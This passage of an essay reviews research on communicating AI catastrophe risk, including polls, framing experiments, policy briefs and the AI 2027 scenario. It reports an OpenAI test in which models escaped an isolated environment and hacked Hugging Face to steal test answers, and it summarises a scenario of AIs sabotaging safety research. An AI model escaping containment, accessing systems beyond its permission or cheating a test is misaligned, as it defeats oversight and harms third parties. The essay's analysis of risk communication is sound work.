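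Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why messages about extinction did poorly: reminders of death make people defensive, people underestimate exponential growth, and the danger has no connection to their own experience. They admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that these explanations apply to AI. The third is the most promising, because in Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiments, a risk felt much closer to people who wrote about their own lives.

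The ranking may also be out of date, because extinction may seem less remote to Americans now than it did in October 2025. In a September poll reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. The poll came after warnings from industry figures.

Some critics worry that talking about extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments, published in April 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its present harms or benefits, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. The catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe,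 but participants still worried more about present problems such as bias and job losses.

This agrees with the Seismic ranking of what people worry about most, but not with the conclusion that messages about extinction are ineffective. When researchers measured the change in concern, they found that warnings of catastrophe raised it and that concern about present harms persisted.

### Fear, hope and credibility

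More fear does not necessarily mean more support for a policy. Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about catastrophic AI risk. One article covered only the dangers, one emphasized promising work to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope. The write-up does not date the experiment, but some of the questions were copied from 2023 polls.

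The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Of its readers, 9% rated existential risk "extremely high", the top of a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group, and they were a third as likely as the control group to choose "extremely low". But readers found the frightening article less credible, which reduced its effect.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, although the differences between the three were not statistically reliable. Readers of the hopeful article thought regulation was more likely to work, which may explain why they supported it without being as frightened. The frightening article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Both the frightening and the hopeful article slightly increased people's intentions to read more about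 the risks or discuss them.

These results are tentative. Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The study also used only one article for each tone, so something other than tone could have produced an article's effect. Still, it makes sense that people who hear about a danger also want to know whether anything can be done about it.

### A real incident

The frightening article's credibility problem also came up in focus groups run by the research firm Engagious. In dial tests, participants turn a dial to show their reaction as they listen to a script. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and 13 and 20 August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

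The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of a recent event.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that, during an internal test of hacking skills, its models had exploited an unknown software flaw to get out of an isolated environment and onto the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the test answers.

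Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect", and that future dangers which had sounded like conjecture or fearmongering in the first round now seemed plausible. The story involved no dead child or grieving parent, and seems to have worked by giving people a precedent, which warnings about AI catastrophe usually lack.

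This is weak evidence about whether the incident works better than the executives' warnings. Engagious does not report the size of the groups or of the effect, and focus groups are usually small. No control group heard the old script in August. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, which scored much better, and it acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction. News about AI over those weeks could also have affected people's responses. A proper test would randomly assign people to hear either the executives' warnings or the incident, with the rest of the script unchanged.

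The incident does bear on how likely a catastrophe is, because many scenarios require AI systems to escape an environment meant to contain them. Evidence that this can happen should make all of those scenarios somewhat more probable, but how much more depends on details that a short script can easily leave out. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks and turned off its usual safeguards for the test. It described them as "hyperfocused" on a narrow goal, whereas the headline of Fatimah (2026), *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, suggests something closer to a rebellion. Both accounts describe real hacking, but they could give a listener quite different ideas of what the models might do next.

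It is also unclear how much the incident mattered for policy. Engagious had already found in July that participants, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe, supported all six of its proposed measures, including government testing of AI systems and a crisis "kill switch". Conservatives were still wary of "more regulation" as a general idea in August, and some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently.

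## Evidence from officials and real campaigns

### Policy briefs for lawmakers

Most of the experiments described so far tested members of the public. Officials may respond differently, because they receive more documents than they can read, answer to voters, and spend much of their time weighing competing requests.

In 2011, Ross Brownson and colleagues published one of the few experiments on officials. They wrote four versions of a policy brief on mammography screening, two built around a story and two around data, with either state or local figures. They randomly assigned one version to each of 291 legislators, legislative staff and executive-branch administrators in six US states. All three groups found the briefs understandable and credible, with average ratings between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5. But staffers found the story with state figures most useful, while legislators preferred the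 data with state figures.

The evidence is too thin to support a theory about why staffers and legislators differed, such as that staffers want an anecdote for a speech and legislators want figures to defend a vote. The p-values were .041 for staffers and .018 for legislators, and there were twelve comparisons, four outcomes for each of three groups. If the briefs made no difference and the outcomes were unrelated, there would still be about a 12% chance of getting at least two p-values below .05.

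*Effectively communicating with local policymakers* (Dodson, Parks and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar trial with 331 elected local officials, about 4% of those invited. Each official received one of four briefs arguing for changes to zoning rules to reduce obesity: a conventional brief, one that explained risks with simple figures and graphics, one with a narrative, or one that combined the narrative with the figures and graphics. The narrative followed people in similar situations, one living in an area zoned only for single-family houses and another in an area of mixed uses.

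Of the officials who read the narrative brief, 37% said they would probably use it, compared with 43% of those who read the conventional version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap was much larger on whether the brief gave local governments a strong reason to act, with 32% of the narrative's readers agreeing and 59% of the conventional brief's. More of the narrative's readers said it had affected them emotionally (39% against 26%), and Dodson and colleagues recommend stories for raising awareness on that basis, but this difference was not statistically reliable either. An official might reasonably find a story believable and still want to know whether the policy works for other people.

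Officials in both trials said what they would do. Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022) came closer to measuring behaviour. In *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, they emailed state legislators about child maltreatment and tracked their engagement. Some emails gave national figures, some gave figures for the legislator's own state, and some added what the problem cost that state. According to Dodson and colleagues, the local economic evidence increased engagement, but only among Democrats.

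This is hard to apply to AI. Mammography has decades of patient data, and a zoning board can visit a neighbourhood that has tried the policy. In Dodson and colleagues' survey, 92% of officials said data on their own area were important in deciding what to work on. An advocate can give a legislator local figures on jobs or data centres, but not on human extinction.

### Probabilities for national security officials

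Military and intelligence officials are a closer match, because they often have to judge unique events on incomplete evidence. They have also long tended to avoid numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military planners privately put the chance of success at about 30%. Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount in *Value of Precision* that the Joint Chiefs told President Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's author thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

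Defenders of vague language worry that a number makes a guess look scientific and so encourages rash action. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this with 407 officials at two American military colleges, most of them officers around the rank of colonel. The officials read about a proposed operation, such as a raid to rescue hostages in Syria. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the site and that, if they were, special forces could "very likely" get them out alive. Others read 65% and 80% instead.

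Officials were more cautious when they saw numbers instead of words. Among the 199 officials who considered only the hostage raid, average support for it fell from 5.33 with words to 4.52 with numbers on a seven-point scale, while support for waiting for more information rose from 3.14 to 4.11. The other 208 officials considered three operations. They were also more willing to wait when they saw numbers, but numbers had no reliable effect on their overall support for the operations (a fall of 0.10 points). A parallel sample of the public became more cautious on both measures.

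Friedman and colleagues could not say why numbers had this effect. Part of the reason may be that people multiply the probabilities when they see numbers, but not when they read "likely" and "very likely." With a 65% chance that the hostages are there and an 80% chance of saving them if they are, the chance of success is 52%, roughly a coin toss.

Officials did do worse with numbers when they had to produce the estimates themselves. In a second experiment, they judged the chances that various statements about world affairs were true, using either percentages or a list of seven phrases. Those using percentages did 14% worse on a standard measure of error. Their estimates were more extreme, averaging 26 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 19 for those using phrases, and they were too often wrong when they strayed that far. Most of the gap came from the weakest forecasters, and there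 was no reliable difference among the better half. Other ways of converting the phrases into numbers put the gap at 6% to 11%. Training may help. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a study of 1,894 national security officials, found that two minutes of instruction significantly improved their judgments.

This suggests that an official who hears a probability of AI catastrophe may become more cautious, but not which policy the official will consider cautious. The raid was plainly the risky choice in the hostage scenario, but officials may disagree about which AI policy is risky. One may think it is riskier to build more powerful systems, while another may think it is riskier to restrain American companies and hope that China does the same. The officials in the experiment also saw one estimate from one set of analysts, whereas AI experts disagree widely about p(doom),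 and nobody has tested how officials respond to such disagreement.

### AI 2027

The best-known scenario used to warn people about AI is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues at the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It tells a story, with dates, about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In early 2027 the company's AI systems come close to automating programming, and China steals the leading model. The systems speed up the research that improves them, and by the end of the year they far surpass people at every cognitive task. Staff find signs that the AIs are sabotaging safety research, someone leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. If the company keeps racing, the AIs kill almost everyone with a bioweapon in 2030, but if it slows down,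 they turn out to be safe, with some luck.

Separate forecasts on computing power, timelines, the speed of AI progress, AI goals and security accompany the story. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, the co-author Eli Lifland said that the team put most of its computing forecast straight into the scenario, but that the forecasts of when and how fast AI would improve came later and mainly explained reasoning already in the story. Moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting.

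Lifland said the team wrote a scenario because people often talked about an AI takeover without working out how one would happen, and because a concrete account gives critics something specific to dispute. The team also wanted a wide audience, and thought a story would feel more real than an abstract argument and be easier to read to the end. AI Futures Project's *About Us* credits the blogger Scott Alexander with rewriting the text to make it engaging.

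The authors tried to write a good ending that would still work if making AI safe took much longer than a few months, but they could not make the necessary international politics believable. They included a good ending anyway, partly because a single ending might have made them seem more certain than they were.

A reader could still get the wrong probabilities from the story. Lifland thought there was only about a 10% or 20% chance that AIs would develop the goals the story gives them. He also put the chance that misaligned AI would kill *all* humans below 50%, though many of his co-authors put it close to 50% when they wrote the story. By the conjunction rule, the whole story is less likely than any of its parts.

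Leaving out everything improbable would also mislead. Lifland gives the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always chose the most likely outcome would never include it, yet over three years it has about a 67% chance of happening at least once. A realistic scenario needs some surprises, even though each one probably won't happen.

### A reader in the White House

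*AI 2027* drew more attention than its authors expected, and Lifland put it at about the 90th percentile of what he had thought possible. Douthat (2025) interviewed Kokotajlo on a *New York Times* podcast in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Soon afterwards, Vice President JD Vance told Douthat that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on".

Douthat asked Vance whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and wondered whether China would pause too. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, cites the interview as evidence that readers take AI 2027 as a cautionary tale about competition with China rather than unsafe AI.

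A reader who already favours racing can conclude from the text that the United States should guard its models better and keep going. China's theft of the model narrows America's lead and makes slowing down look dangerous. Even in the good ending, the Chinese AIs are misaligned and the American ones are not. The text was meant to show instead that the race itself leads both sides to cut corners.

But the interview is poor evidence that the scenario pushed Vance towards racing. In February 2025, two months before the scenario was published, he had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The interview is equally poor evidence that the scenario made him more worried. An official may read a report because the subject already interests him, or mention it because the interviewer has just discussed it with its author. To show that the scenario changed a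 decision, we would need to know which decision, and have some idea of what he would have done without reading it.

In *AI 2040*, a forum thread Tremlett (2026) opened on the team's next scenario, one commenter struggled to see who these projects were for, since politicians neither knew nor cared about them. Vance is a counterexample to the claim that politicians don't know about them. The AI Futures Project has also run more than 30 rounds of a four-hour role-playing exercise that begins partway through the story, and the players have included congressional staffers. The exercise gives them much closer contact with the scenario than a podcast would, but nobody has published a comparison of what players and similar non-players later did.

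Lifland believes that people who came to AI safety through the scenario have a clearer idea of the danger than those who came by other routes, but he was disappointed not to see better criticism and more rival scenarios. The team had offered $2,500 for good rival scenarios.

### The date in the title

The title caused a different problem. On the day the scenario came out, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the rapid takeoff in AI capabilities had already moved to 2028, and that others on the team had later medians. The team kept 2027 in the title because it was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

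The most likely year and the median can differ considerably. Someone might think 2027 likelier than any other single year but still think AI will probably arrive after 2030, because the remaining probability is spread over decades. The distinction is sound, but a title is too short to explain it. Lifland said the name led more people to focus on the date than the team had anticipated, and some were annoyed to learn that 2027 was not the authors' median.

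Kokotajlo later moved his median forecast for AGI from 2028 to about 2030. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI at least as good as top experts at nearly all cognitive work. News articles reported the change in his forecast, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the press had misunderstood it. The team had caused some of the confusion, because its website displayed results based on Lifland's assumptions, which gave later dates, and journalists attributed them to the better-known Kokotajlo. The site now shows Kokotajlo's results by default.

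The forecasts have since moved back toward earlier dates. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the team's dates slightly earlier again. It estimates that AI has progressed at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and that continuing at 75% would produce an automated coder in mid-2027. Brendan Halstead, who has joined the forecasting team, is less sure and gives a 60% chance by January 2030. All these forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

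The update also lists mistakes. The scenario has China consolidating its AI projects in mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened. The team calls its forecast of public attention to AI its biggest error. Lifland has accepted some detailed criticisms of the original timelines model, including several by the blogger titotal, and the team changed the model in response. He rejects titotal's broader view that this kind of forecasting has little value.

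The team defends its specific predictions mainly by arguing that they let people check later who was right. It compares the work to the US military's war games about Taiwan, which are useful even though no real war would follow the script. This is a good defence of including dates in a forecast, but a weaker defence of putting one in the title of a public warning, because many people who never read the reasoning will hear about a revision. In this case, they may have heard that the danger had receded shortly before the team decided it was nearer again.

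### Ten endings

Kokotajlo told the Lawfare podcast that with unlimited time the team would have described a range of futures. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, did something similar in *The future of AI*, which contains five scenarios. They differ mainly in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor dominates or many compete. Each scenario branches into two endings.

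In the "Plateau" scenario, a shortage of good data stalls progress by late 2026. One branch leads to a mild "AI winter" with cheap, useful tools, and the other to a late breakthrough in freely available models, followed by a wave of automated hacking. CFG asks policymakers to test proposals against all the scenarios and look for measures that work in most of them. A rule that makes sense only if superintelligence arrives in 2027 would fail that test, while better cybersecurity would probably pass.

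A set of scenarios is also harder to discredit. Progress has not stalled in 2026, so "Plateau" already looks wrong on a central point, but this does little harm to the other four. But ten endings give a reader little idea of which to worry about, and an official can prepare for the most comfortable one. The set as a whole is also hard to prove wrong, so it offers less of the accountability that *AI 2027* aimed for.

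Governments seem comfortable with scenarios. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which updates a report from the year before, gives policymakers five scenarios for testing their assumptions. The AI Futures Project still uses a single scenario, but for a different purpose. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes what the group thinks governments *should* do. In the scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, so readers are unlikely to mistake it for a recommendation to race.

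### The Day After and the extinction statement

The most famous example of a catastrophe story reaching a president is *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. About 100 million Americans watched it on ABC on 20 November 1983. Ronald Reagan had seen it the month before and wrote in his diary that it was very effective and left him "greatly depressed".

Reagan's diary is good evidence that the film affected his feelings, but much weaker evidence that it affected his policy, although people often credit it with turning him towards arms control. He concluded in the same entry that the United States must do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war, which either a supporter or an opponent of new missiles could have written. Days after the broadcast, the first American Pershing II missiles arrived in West Germany as planned. In 1987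 Reagan signed a treaty eliminating such missiles, but this followed four more years of other influences, including a new Soviet leader who wanted a deal.

Nuclear war also had an advantage as a subject. Viewers already knew about Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so the film did not have to persuade anyone that a nuclear bomb could destroy a city. This limits the comparison with AI but doesn't rule it out, because the attack on Kansas and its victims were fictional and evidently still moved Reagan, who knew a lot about the real weapons. A story about AI has to make the danger believable as well as vivid, which may be why a real hacking incident was received so well in Engagious' focus groups.

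Another approach is to invoke the memory of other disasters. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Signatories included Hinton, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman. The statement gives no probability, so people who put the risk at 1% and at 50% could both sign it, and readers had no figure to compare with their own guess. Readers could learn from it that many experts took the risk seriously, but not how large those experts thought it was.

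Eight days after the statement, the British government announced that it would host the first global summit on AI safety. But Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had already met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic six days before the statement. The statement may have helped bring about the summit, or the same worries may have produced both.

Online videos raise this problem on a larger scale. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours made one about *AI 2027*. Its page introducing the video, *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means*, mentions Douthat's interview and Vance's claim to have read the report. Attention from one audience becomes a reason for the next to pay attention, whether or not anyone has changed their mind. A view count also doesn't show how long people watched, what they believed beforehand or whether they did anything afterwards. Campaigners could learn more by promoting a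 video in randomly chosen congressional districts and comparing how many people contacted their representatives there and elsewhere.
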